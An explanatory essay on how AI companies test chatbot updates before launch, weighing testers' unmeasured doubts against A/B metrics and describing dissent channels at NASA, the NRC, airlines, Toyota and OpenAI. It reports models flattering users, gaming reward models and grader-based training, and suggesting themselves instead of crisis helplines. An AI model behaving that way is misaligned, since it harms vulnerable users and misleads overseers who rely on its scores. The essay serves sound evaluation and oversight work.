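To check that Bloom works, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to have ten different quirks and compared them with uninstructed copies. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is a good result, but a quirk that comes from an explicit instruction may be easier to detect than one that developed during training.

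The researchers also compared the judges' scores with their own on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the researchers, where 1 would mean they ranked the transcripts in exactly the same order. But there were only three or four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviors, so a company would need to check the judge again on the behavior it cares about.

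The choice of model to play the user can matter even more. One quirk was to become steadily peppier, which a human tester might notice. The quirky and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, but by about 6 points when other models did. A company that had used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that a tester who reported the quirk was mistaken.

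Neither tool measures how often a fault occurs in real use. Anthropic says Petri's scores are mainly meaningful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could elicit a behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. A threshold for either tool should therefore be based on the difference between the candidate's score and the baseline's.

### The sycophancy tests OpenAI added

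After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests, and by August it had tested GPT-5. It scored the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke flattery, with lower scores being better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also checked random samples of real answers in early A/B tests. GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

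The check on real answers is more convincing because it didn't depend on prompts chosen in advance. But OpenAI had also scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. This training reduces whatever the grader labels as flattery, but it can leave or even encourage flattery that the grader misses. If OpenAI used a similar grader for the A/B test, the test would miss the same flattery. Kirgis and colleagues used their own definition and still found a good deal of sycophancy in GPT-5, although they had deliberately chosen difficult scenarios.

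OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for two more problems that had long worried testers and users. One checks whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence, and the other checks how it responds to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

| Share of acceptable answers | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
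| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. This is a sensible way to start a test, since a model could fail any of the prompts. But it favors the new model, because the test covers the old model's known weaknesses and not any that the update introduced. On these tests, failures fell by about 95% for emotional reliance and 90% for mental health, while OpenAI estimates the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in this area by 65–80%.

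### Anthropic's experts and the 98% score

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic tested the model in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It responded appropriately in 98% of them, the highest rate of any Claude model up to then. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 78% and Opus 4.6 had scored 82%.

Anthropic's subject matter experts then read the transcripts and found faults that the automated grader had no criteria for. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes delayed or left out referrals to crisis services, or suggested itself as an alternative to a helpline. It asked for details of injuries without a clinical reason and agreed with users who were afraid to seek help.

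For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic split the grader into one for suicide and one for self-harm, to better account for what the experts had seen. Sonnet 4.6's 76% came from these new graders. The drop mostly reflects a stricter test rather than a worse model, although routine changes to the test may also have contributed.

The original grader couldn't have produced the new criteria, and the experts had no way to arrive at the 76% figure. Because the score didn't look bad, a company that reads transcripts only after bad scores would not have read these.

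### What the numbers can leave out

The goblin count was accurate, but it may not have measured what users disliked. They had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a model can be overfamiliar without mentioning goblins. The loan test has a similar gap because it covers only first replies, and some of the worst advice came later, when the candidate offered to help the tester win over her husband. To check whether a measure captures what the tester sensed, the company can show her unlabeled answers that score well and ask whether they still bother her.

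People's standards can also shift while they grade, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched people grade a language model's outputs and found that people needed criteria before they could grade, but discovered many of their criteria only by grading. Some participants marked an output as bad just to be consistent with their earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad.

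If the people labeling the 200 replies decide after 80 that "Be careful!" doesn't count as naming a risk, their first 80 labels will follow a different rule from the rest. They can avoid this by labeling a practice batch, writing down the rule they settle on, and then labeling new replies. If the rule changes again, they should start over, still without knowing which model wrote each reply.

A later rule isn't always better, though. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) suggests that people who revise their criteria may partly just be adapting to the particular outputs they have seen, and notes that language models do this too. In the loan example, a rule based on 80 answers about family loans might work badly for answers about a plan to quit a job.

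LLM judges are also a problem if they share the faults of the models they grade, as GPT-4o may have in VibeCheck. A judge that favors flattering answers will pass a flattering model. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had models from three companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) judge every transcript. This helps with faults specific to one company's models but not with those common to all three, so people still need to read some of the answers that every judge approved.

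A test loses value once engineers start to train on it. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian-language report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study which found that sycophancy has become worse over the years, even though it is now a well-known fault with many published tests. Nearly half of the weaknesses in the study disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. So publicizing a fault often seems to help, but a good score on a familiar test doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

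This is why half of the loan prompts are locked away. If engineers improve the candidate and its score rises on the prompts they have seen but not on the reserved ones, they have mostly taught it to handle those particular prompts. Even reserved prompts have limits. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifying which alignment tests it had built after training and cautioning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Tests also become less useful when models get too good at them. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content could no longer distinguish its recent models, so the company wrote a harder one with longer conversations.

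### Acting before there is a measurement

A company should act on some red flags before measuring them. If a transcript shows the candidate model discouraging a suicidal user from calling a helpline, the company can start on a fix while someone else finds out how often this happens.

Anthropic did roughly this with Sonnet 4.6. It had no score for the faults its experts had found, but it changed the Claude.ai system prompt to make the model offer crisis resources without delay and stop validating users' reluctance to seek help. After more testing, Anthropic thought the new prompt had reduced the faults to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. It revised the graders later. The Claude.ai prompt doesn't apply to the API, so Anthropic could only recommend that developers who use the API adopt similar wording.

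Acting early also makes sense when the response takes little effort and is easy to undo. OpenAI didn't need to count goblin mentions again before telling GPT-5.5 to stop making them, and users who wanted them could remove the instruction. Delaying a candidate for a few days, or releasing it to fewer users at first, is similar. OpenAI's promise after the April 2025 rollback to let testers' doubts block a launch is a stronger measure.

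A deadline can also justify acting early on a fault that seems trivial. Flawed examples are much harder to remove once a new model has started training on them, so a suspicious reward signal is worth investigating before the next training run, even if no one has measured the harm.

Retraining a model because one tester dislikes its tone is expensive and may introduce new faults, such as coldness in place of flattery, so the company should usually measure the problem first. This may not take long. Gupta and colleagues took only a few days to design, refine and generate tests for four behaviors, including sycophancy toward users with delusions.

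## Weighing testers' doubts against good metrics

Sometimes a candidate model wins its A/B test but a tester thinks something is wrong with it, and the company has to decide on the launch before anyone has measured the suspected problem. To weigh the test result against the tester's doubt, the reviewer has to estimate how often testers doubt good updates and how often faulty updates win A/B tests.

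### A flag followed by a good A/B test

In a hypothetical example, one in 20 of a chatbot company's updates has a serious behavioral fault. The company's testers flag 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones.

Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The testers flag 30 of the faulty ones and 95 of the sound ones, so 30 of the 125 flagged updates (24%) are faulty and the other 95 are false alarms. A flag therefore raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 24%.

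Next comes the A/B test. Suppose that 80% of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones pass it. Among the flagged updates, 24 faulty ones and about 85.5 sound ones pass, and 24 out of 109.5 is about 22%. The same calculation in odds shows how much each piece of evidence contributes:

(1/19) × (0.6/0.1) × (0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.28

The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. The flag multiplies them by 6 and the A/B pass by only 0.89, which leaves odds of 0.28 to 1, or a 22% probability. The result would be different with another kind of A/B test.

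| How the fault affects the A/B test | Faulty updates that pass | Sound updates that pass | Probability of a fault after a flag and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users barely notice it | 80% | 90% | 22% |
| Users usually notice and dislike it | 30% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Users like it, as with flattery | 95% | 90% | 25% |

In the last row, the good result makes a fault slightly more likely than the flag alone did.

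A test with 100,000 users does not necessarily outweigh one tester's remark. The size of the test only makes it more certain that users preferred the candidate. If they would have preferred a faulty model too, their preference is weak evidence that the candidate is sound.

A pass rate of about 90% is plausible for chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch raised engagement in weeklong A/B tests. Nobody has published how often updates with serious behavioral faults pass such tests, which is the more important number.

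The result depends even more on how often testers flag sound updates. If they flag 30% of them instead of 10%, the probability of a fault after a flag and an ordinary pass is under 9%. The starting rate of faulty updates also matters. OpenAI withdrew one of its five major updates to GPT-4o. If one update in five were faulty and testers flagged 10% of sound ones, the probability of a fault after the same flag and pass would be 57%. But one case in five is compatible with almost any true rate from 1% to 70%, so a reviewer should try several starting rates and see whether the decision changes.

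### When to hold the launch

Given a 22% probability of a fault, the company still has to compare the loss from a delay with the harm it might prevent before deciding what to do. Let *P* be the probability of a fault, *H* the harm that finding it before launch would avoid, *C* the loss from a delay, and *d* the chance of finding the fault during the delay if there is one.

- Launching now has an expected cost of *P* × *H*.
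- Holding costs *C*, plus the harm from a fault that the delay fails to find: *C* + *P* × (1 − *d*) × *H*.

Holding is cheaper when:

*P* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose launching with a fault would do ten times as much harm as a week's delay, and the delay has a 60% chance of finding the fault. If the probability of a fault is 22%, the expected harm prevented by delaying is 0.22 × 0.6 × 10, or about 1.3 times the harm of the delay, so the company should hold. If the A/B test catches most faults, the probability is 9.5% and the figure is only 0.57, so the company should launch. That remains true even if a delay were certain to find the fault, because the figure would rise only to 0.95. If flattery helps faulty updates pass, the figure is 1.5 with the same 60% chance of finding the fault, which favors holding.

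With an ordinary A/B test, a company that followed this rule would hold about 11% of its updates, and nearly four out of five of the held updates would turn out to be sound. People should know this in advance, because otherwise, after three delays in which no problem is found, someone will conclude that the testers are useless.

The chance of finding the fault depends a lot on how specific the complaint is. If a tester says the candidate praises bad business plans, someone can check that in a day. If she says only that it feels off, a week of looking might have a 30% chance of success, and the left side drops to about 0.66. It is still worth spending an hour going through transcripts with her, which may make the complaint specific enough to justify a longer delay.

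Delay can also hurt users. While the company waits, people keep using the baseline, which may give worse medical answers or flatter them more than the candidate would. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5 over a complaint about its tone, people would have been left with GPT-4o for longer.

These downsides are hard to measure on one scale, though companies do it for smaller decisions. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes one example. A marketing team wanted to add three shopping offers to the MSN home page and expected them to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. Microsoft assigned a dollar value to each click and page view, then tested the offers on 5% of US users for 12 days. Clicks fell by only 0.35%, but the lost clicks were worth more than the expected ad revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

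Nobody can objectively put a number on the harm of a manic episode this way. The "ten times" in the example is a value judgment, and the company has a reason to choose a low number, since the delay costs it money while its users suffer most of the harm. Writing the number down at least lets other people object to it.

### Metrics that improve when the product gets worse

Before relying on good metrics, a reviewer can ask which of them would look worse if the tester were right. Scores that couldn't have detected the fault shouldn't reassure the reviewer, however many there are. If the tester thinks the candidate model writes fragile code, a good coding evaluation might well show it, and a high score should count against her doubt. If she thinks the model flatters people, the coding score is irrelevant, and the thumbs-up count may be misleading because people may like being flattered.

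*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an extreme case of misleading metrics at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results, yet searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked better than the results. Anyone who judged the experiment by these two metrics alone would have released the bug.

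Kohavi and colleagues recommended counting how often people come back to the search engine, since satisfied users return. This makes sense for search because bad results don't win users over. It works less well for chatbots because flattery can also bring people back. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest this, as does the return rate of HH, the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

User ratings are also weak because raters can't easily mark a reply down for what it leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or that person's point of view. The invented tester's complaint about the restaurant loan was also about something missing.

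OpenAI later admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how sycophantic HH was. HH's good result in those tests was therefore hardly any evidence about whether the testers were right. If users like flattery as much as the experiments suggest, the result should have made the testers' doubts slightly more credible.

### Evidence that overlaps

The multiplication in the example is valid only if the flag and the A/B result are independent both among faulty updates and among sound ones. Otherwise the reviewer may count the same evidence twice.

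HH's A/B test counted the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had used to train the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to earn them whether it is sound or faulty, so a rise in thumbs-ups mostly confirmed that the training had worked. A jump in thumbs-downs would still have been worth investigating because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

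Meta had a related problem with V12, the twelfth version of its chat model. The company trains reward models to predict which replies people will prefer, and uses them both to train new versions of the chat model and to compare versions. A reward model trained on real users' conversations scored V12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Another, trained on internal conversations, scored V12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the number of people who engaged hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

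Meta concluded that it had overfitted V12 to its reward model. Nie and colleagues now treat an unusually high score, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a red flag. They also decided not to use predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

V12 is a good example of an A/B test catching what another metric missed. But the test measured engagement, and none of the main response metrics Nie and colleagues list covers sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the project. They count this as an improvement, but a skeptical tester might ask how much of it was flattery.

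A new training method can also be a reason to assume from the start that a fault is more likely. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. A few notorious cases can't show how common such harm is, but a company that adds user ratings to its training for the first time shouldn't assume that the update is as safe as its earlier ones.

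Testers' opinions overlap too. Suppose each of two testers flags 60% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones. If both flag an update independently, each flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 6, and together they raise the probability from 5% to about 65%. But if the second tester has already heard the first one's doubts, she may flag 90% of faulty updates and 70% of sound ones. Her flag then multiplies the odds by less than 1.3, and the two flags together raise the probability to only 29%.

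Larger groups have the same problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of testers' errors has a correlation of *r*, the correction is the same as for rerun prompts, and *n* testers are worth this many independent ones:

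*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If testers' judgments have a correlation of 0.5, ten testers provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and even 1,000 provide less than two independent ones would. Testers who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes if they come from one team, have used the same baseline for months and try the same prompts. A reviewer who hears that "everyone on the team" dislikes the candidate should ask which testers noticed the problem before someone else mentioned it.

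The same discount applies when everyone on the team loves the candidate.

### The case for trusting metrics

People who run controlled experiments have good reasons to distrust expert opinion. At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues found that about a third of ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it worse. These ideas had already passed internal review, and someone had thought each one worth building. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists lower success rates of 15% at Bing, about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search.

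Insiders are also bad at guessing which ideas will succeed. Microsoft's experimentation team offered a polo shirt to anyone who could predict at least six of eight A/B results. The possible answers were A wins, B wins or no significant difference. More than 200 people tried, and nobody won. They got 2.3 right on average, while random guessing would have produced about 2.7. The team may have chosen tests with surprising results, but the score is still poor for people whose jobs involve making such choices.

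Without data, the most powerful person often decides. Microsoft's experimenters called this the HiPPO, for "highest-paid person's opinion". One of their examples comes from Amazon, where an engineer, Greg Linden, built a prototype that recommended products based on a customer's shopping cart. A marketing senior vice president thought it would distract people from paying, and Linden was told to stop. He ran an experiment anyway, and the feature was highly beneficial.

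A mistaken doubt can cost a company a lot of money. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter on online experiments, describes a simple change to Bing that the company delayed for months because nobody could tell how valuable it was. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

In a launch review, this is a serious argument against relying on testers. They are few, they resemble one another, and their doubts may just be a dislike of change. An A/B test collects responses from thousands of the people who will use the model. If an unmeasured feeling can stop a launch, a senior employee who dislikes the candidate can present a personal preference as a safety concern, and no one can prove them wrong.

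### Why a failed idea differs from a missed harm

The experiments at Microsoft and elsewhere show that insiders are poor at predicting what will improve a chosen metric. But a tester with doubts usually isn't making that prediction. She may expect users to prefer the candidate and still think it will give them bad advice. In that case, an A/B win doesn't contradict her, and the quiz about polo shirts is weak evidence about whether she is right.

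The errors also have different consequences. Launching a feature that does nothing wastes some engineering time. Wrongly cancelling a good one loses revenue, sometimes a great deal, but the company can usually launch it later. A chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking their medication may do irreversible harm. Kohavi's evidence is a good reason to use experiments to choose between two button designs, but a weaker reason to use them to override a warning about harm they don't measure.

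Deferring to the highest-paid person's opinion (the "HiPPO") is a danger, but testers are rarely the highest-paid people involved. The HiPPO could as easily come from a senior executive who wants to launch as from one who wants to stop. The low success rate of insiders' ideas is also no particular reason to launch, since the update is itself an insider's idea.

Experienced people can be better at noticing that a result looks wrong than at picking winners. A published study reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements on a web page raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, were skeptical because the effects of such changes are typically under 1%. The original test covered 919 visits. Their three replications, with about 7 million users in total, found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.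 Before the first two replications produced any results, they polled people who had worked on more than ten A/B tests. The median prediction was 0.1%, and nobody predicted more than 8.2%. The respondents volunteered, so this isn't a proper test of expertise, but their predictions were much closer to the replication results than the published figure was.

The same article describes a test of rounded corners at the Wikimedia Foundation that showed an effect of −15%. Staff thought this was implausibly large and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that a bug had made the groups the wrong size. The staff had in effect done a vibe check on a metric, and it uncovered the bug because someone investigated.

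Careful experimenters therefore keep questioning a result even when the metric is good. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer apply the same kind of reasoning as the example above to successful A/B tests. If only 8% of ideas really work, as at Airbnb's search, about 26% of statistically significant wins are false positives, even when the tests are well designed. They recommend repeating tests that give surprising results and cite Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

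Replacing a chatbot's model changes the product far more than changing a button does, so large effects are more believable. In Meta's tests, one version raised engagement per active user by 19.4%. But if a candidate wins by much more than earlier ones did, and a tester says it seems too eager to please, the company has two reasons to read some conversations before accepting the result.

### When a quick rollback is enough

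If a company can withdraw a bad update quickly, waiting prevents less harm. Suppose the harm in the example, ten times the cost of a delay, builds up evenly over 50 days of public use. If the company would notice the fault and restore the old model in five days, the harm only equals the cost of the delay. With a 22% probability of a fault and a 60% chance of finding it, the left side of the rule falls from 1.3 to 0.13, so the company should launch and watch closely.

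This calculation changes if a rollback can't undo some of the harm, such as users losing their savings. If a few users would do something irreversible in those five days, and the company judges that harm to be eight times as bad as the delay, the left side rises to about 1.2 and the company should hold after all.

Rollback also depends on somebody noticing the fault. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o within about five days of starting the HH rollout, but HH's flattery was unusually easy to spot and make fun of. Less obvious faults can last much longer. Microsoft's Office Online lost more than 80% of responses when it changed its rating system from yes/no to five stars, and Microsoft took eight months to detect the problem, analyze it and replace the new version. Kohavi and colleagues think that if a metric drops by 3%, someone is very unlikely to notice and start a project to remove a feature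 the team was proud to launch.

Releasing the update to 5% of users first would reduce a fault's daily harm by about 95%, if those users are typical. But it may also make the fault harder to notice. The small group who tried HH in the A/B test seemed to like it, and the outcry began only when everyone had it and could compare absurd answers. A limited release therefore needs people or software checking for the specific problem the tester described, instead of waiting for complaints.

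Even a fast rollback may not remove the problem. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Some users may already be attached to a new model when the company withdraws it, as many later were to GPT-4o. If engineers have already used the model's answers to train the next one, the fault may come back, as the goblin references in OpenAI's models did. A company that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

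## How staff can raise a concern they cannot yet measure

Testers need a way to report their doubts to a reviewer, and somewhere else to take them if the reviewer dismisses them. Raising a doubt is harder when the tester can't yet say how common the problem is, or exactly what it is. Spaceflight, nuclear regulation, aviation and car manufacturing have all developed ways for staff to raise concerns early, in several cases after a disaster.

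### What a channel needs

At the invented company, the tester who worried about the restaurant loan learns on Monday that the launch decision is on Thursday. She posts her concern in the testers' chat channel. Four colleagues give it a thumbs-up, and one says he noticed something similar. Nobody tells her to keep quiet, but by Wednesday the testers are discussing a login bug without anyone having had to answer her concern.

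| What the channel needs | Why | What a chat channel offers |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who must answer | Otherwise everyone can leave it to someone else | Many readers, none of them responsible |
| A deadline before the launch decision | The answer can still change the decision | None |
| A written reply with reasons | The tester can correct a misunderstanding or appeal | Perhaps a reply, perhaps an emoji |
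| A route past the product team | People who want to launch shouldn't be the only ones who hear the doubt | Only the chance that somebody senior reads it |
| Protection from retaliation | Speaking up can damage a career | None, and the post shows her name to her colleagues |
| A record that survives the launch | The company can later check whether she was right | Old messages that are hard to find |

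Even a chat message that thousands of people read may not change the decision.

### Google's Bard in March 2023

Google released its Bard chatbot to the public on March 21, 2023, under pressure to catch up with ChatGPT. The following month, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard before the release had called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice could kill or seriously injure someone.

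In February, a Google employee posted in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Google still launched Bard a few weeks later.

Google also had a formal risk review. According to Bloomberg, members of the AI governance team concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm, and the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai disputed that the decision was hers alone. She said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, and that they had approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

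In both accounts, the reviewers' assessment changed before it reached decision-makers, but the accounts differ on whether the change weakened it. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing both versions of the assessment. Sending decision-makers the reviewers' original text along with the manager's additions would avoid such a dispute.

Google's more recent model cards describe safety evaluations by people outside the team that developed the model. This separation helps the evaluators, but it doesn't obviously give other Google employees a way to raise a concern when they try a model and find it strange.

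### The Challenger launch and NASA's formal dissent

Much of the thinking about dissent channels goes back to the evening of January 27, 1986. NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, after a night that was forecast to be very cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would stop rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. In *Telecon Meeting*, one of those engineers, Boisjoly, recalled helping to inspect the hardware from the previous coldest launch and seeing signs of a massive leak of hot gas.

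The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how the warning got lost. In a conference call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol presented its concerns and gave its opinion that NASA should delay the launch. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, understood this as advice to delay. His colleague Stanley Reinartz, also on the call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions for the right people to look into. The call also included a recommendation to inform Arnold Aldrich, the program manager one level up, but Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to do so.

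In a second call that evening, Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F, but NASA officials didn't accept this. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had asked for a reassessment and more data to show that the cold was a more serious concern. He conceded the data were not totally conclusive, but said they pointed in the wrong direction and the forecast was far outside anyone's experience. Thiokol's head of engineering then reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management, according to the Online Ethics Center. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

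The commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. They also didn't know that a project manager had waived a launch restriction six times in a row. NASA had imposed the restriction because of O-ring damage. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

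It may have been too confident. Managers closer to the rockets did know about the O-ring damage and believed there was enough margin to fly, so their superiors might have agreed with them. A better channel would have given the engineers a hearing, but they might still have had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Their data didn't show that it would fail, and NASA treated that as a reason to go ahead. A tester with an unmeasured doubt is in much the same position if the company expects her to prove that a candidate is harmful before anyone will look into it.

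NASA created an anonymous safety reporting system in 1987 and a broader process after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Under NASA's governance handbook (2020, amended 2023), a team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or raise a Formal Dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal up to NASA's Administrator. A manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

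NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) makes certain engineering, safety and medical officials responsible for guiding each dissent through the process. Their funding doesn't come from the program under dispute, which gives them less reason to protect its schedule. A company could similarly assign testers' objections to someone who isn't paid from the product team's budget.

The evidence on how well this works is thin. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, refers to numerous cases of dissents leading to changes, including safety improvements. But NASA keeps no central count, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO learned of at least two dissents that had reached the Administrator. An official who had helped with two cases said they took four to seven months. People have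 used the anonymous system more often, filing at least 808 reports in 33 years.

A tester who could only say that a model felt off would probably not qualify for NASA's Formal Dissent, which requires "a clear and sound rationale" and rules out vague opposition. NASA's slides also exclude mere preferences, such as "The other alternative is better."

But the joint statement of facts would work well in a launch review. The invented tester and the product lead could agree that the candidate mentioned a risk in two of ten runs, that the baseline did so in eight, and that nobody has tried other kinds of risky plan. They would still disagree about whether to wait, but the person deciding would know what was in dispute. A joint statement would also have prevented two people from leaving the same call with different ideas of what Thiokol wanted.

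### The nuclear regulator's differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its dissent process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The process now has two formal routes. Employees who help write or review a document can object while it is still a draft, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has adopted a position, almost any employee or contractor can submit a differing professional opinion.

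Under rules the NRC (2023) approved, staff should first try to settle the matter informally. These talks are much like a chat channel, with no time limit and no requirement to track them or keep a written record. The NRC expects them to resolve most disagreements. If the talks fail, a program manager screens the dissenter's submission, and a panel of experts who had no part in the disputed decision reviews it. According to POGO, one panelist is supposed to come from a list the dissenter can provide. A senior manager then gives the dissenter a decision with reasons. Employees can appeal the decision, but contractors can't.

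The process has changed decisions. In 2019, an NRC employee disagreed with the agency about reactor fuel, lost, and appealed. The agency then clarified its policies, and its top career official thanked him for changes that would protect public health and safety.

The NRC's dissent process has also been slow. POGO reports that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the recommended limit was 120. The NRC later set a goal of 135 business days, or about six months. GPT-4o got a new version about every ten weeks in its first year, so two updates would have been released before a dissent on that schedule was resolved.

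In March 2026, the NRC cut its targets to 11–15 business days for non-concurrence and 11–21 for differing professional opinions. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency is trying to meet them by ranking each dispute by its importance to safety, checking whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and freeing the people handling a case from their other work. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. That is encouraging, but two cases can't show whether the reviews are as thorough as before, and the NRC made the changes under pressure from Congress and the White House to work faster.

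Non-concurrence suits an AI company better because it comes before the decision. Even 11 business days is too long if testers get the candidate model a week before launch, so the company would need a faster process or earlier testing.

### Challenge phrases in aviation and Toyota's cord

In 1978, a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. Investigators concluded that the other crew members had either not understood how serious the fuel shortage was or failed to make it clear to the captain. Airlines then began training crews to raise concerns and captains to listen to them.

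One common method gives any crew member four steps of increasing force, known as probe, alert, challenge and emergency. In a launch review, they might sound like this:

- **Probe:** "Has anyone checked how it handles risky plans?"
- **Alert:** "I'm worried that it will help people lose their savings."
- **Challenge:** "I think we should wait until somebody has tested this."
- **Emergency:** "I'm taking this to the head of safety now."

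The earlier steps transfer well to launch reviews, but the last can mean taking the controls in a cockpit, which no tester can do. The first step suits an unmeasured doubt because it only requires a question. With agreed phrases, the listener also knows how worried the speaker is, whereas "it feels off" could mean anything from mild distaste to alarm.

Research on this kind of training generally finds that crews like it and communicate better in simulators afterward. Showing that it prevents crashes is much harder, because crashes are rare and aircraft have also become safer.

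Toyota asks for even less explanation. Any worker on its assembly line who notices a problem can pull a cord to call over a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a set point and stops only if they haven't solved the problem by then. At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, in the early 1990s, a typical worker pulled the cord about a dozen times per shift, and only about one of those pulls stopped the line.

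Workers at Toyota use the cord, but its effect on quality is hard to separate from the effects of everything else Toyota does. Some other carmakers installed similar cords and found that workers were reluctant to pull them because managers still cared mostly about keeping the line moving.

A slightly too eager chatbot is harder to recognize than a loose door handle, so an AI company can't expect to settle each flag in a minute. It could still promise that someone will look at the transcript with the tester within an hour or two. That review would settle most flags, and the tester would get help describing the problem soon after she noticed it.

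### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, covers more than severe risks and broken laws. It urges staff to speak up about "something that feels off", although it ties this to possible breaches of law or policy and serious risks to health or safety. Its examples of AI safety concerns include misleading outputs that could cause harm and gaps in launch processes.

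OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, so a tester wouldn't need proof. She would be covered if she believed that a candidate model flattered people into bad decisions, but probably not if she just found the model tiresome and had no reason to think it could hurt someone.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, including during launches. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI opened in April 2024. Compliance consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already handling the concern, or escalate the concern to senior leaders, a committee of the board or the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leadership on severe risks.

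The review is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. This narrow aim is sensible because the Challenger engineers' warning failed at this point, and the same may have happened with HH.

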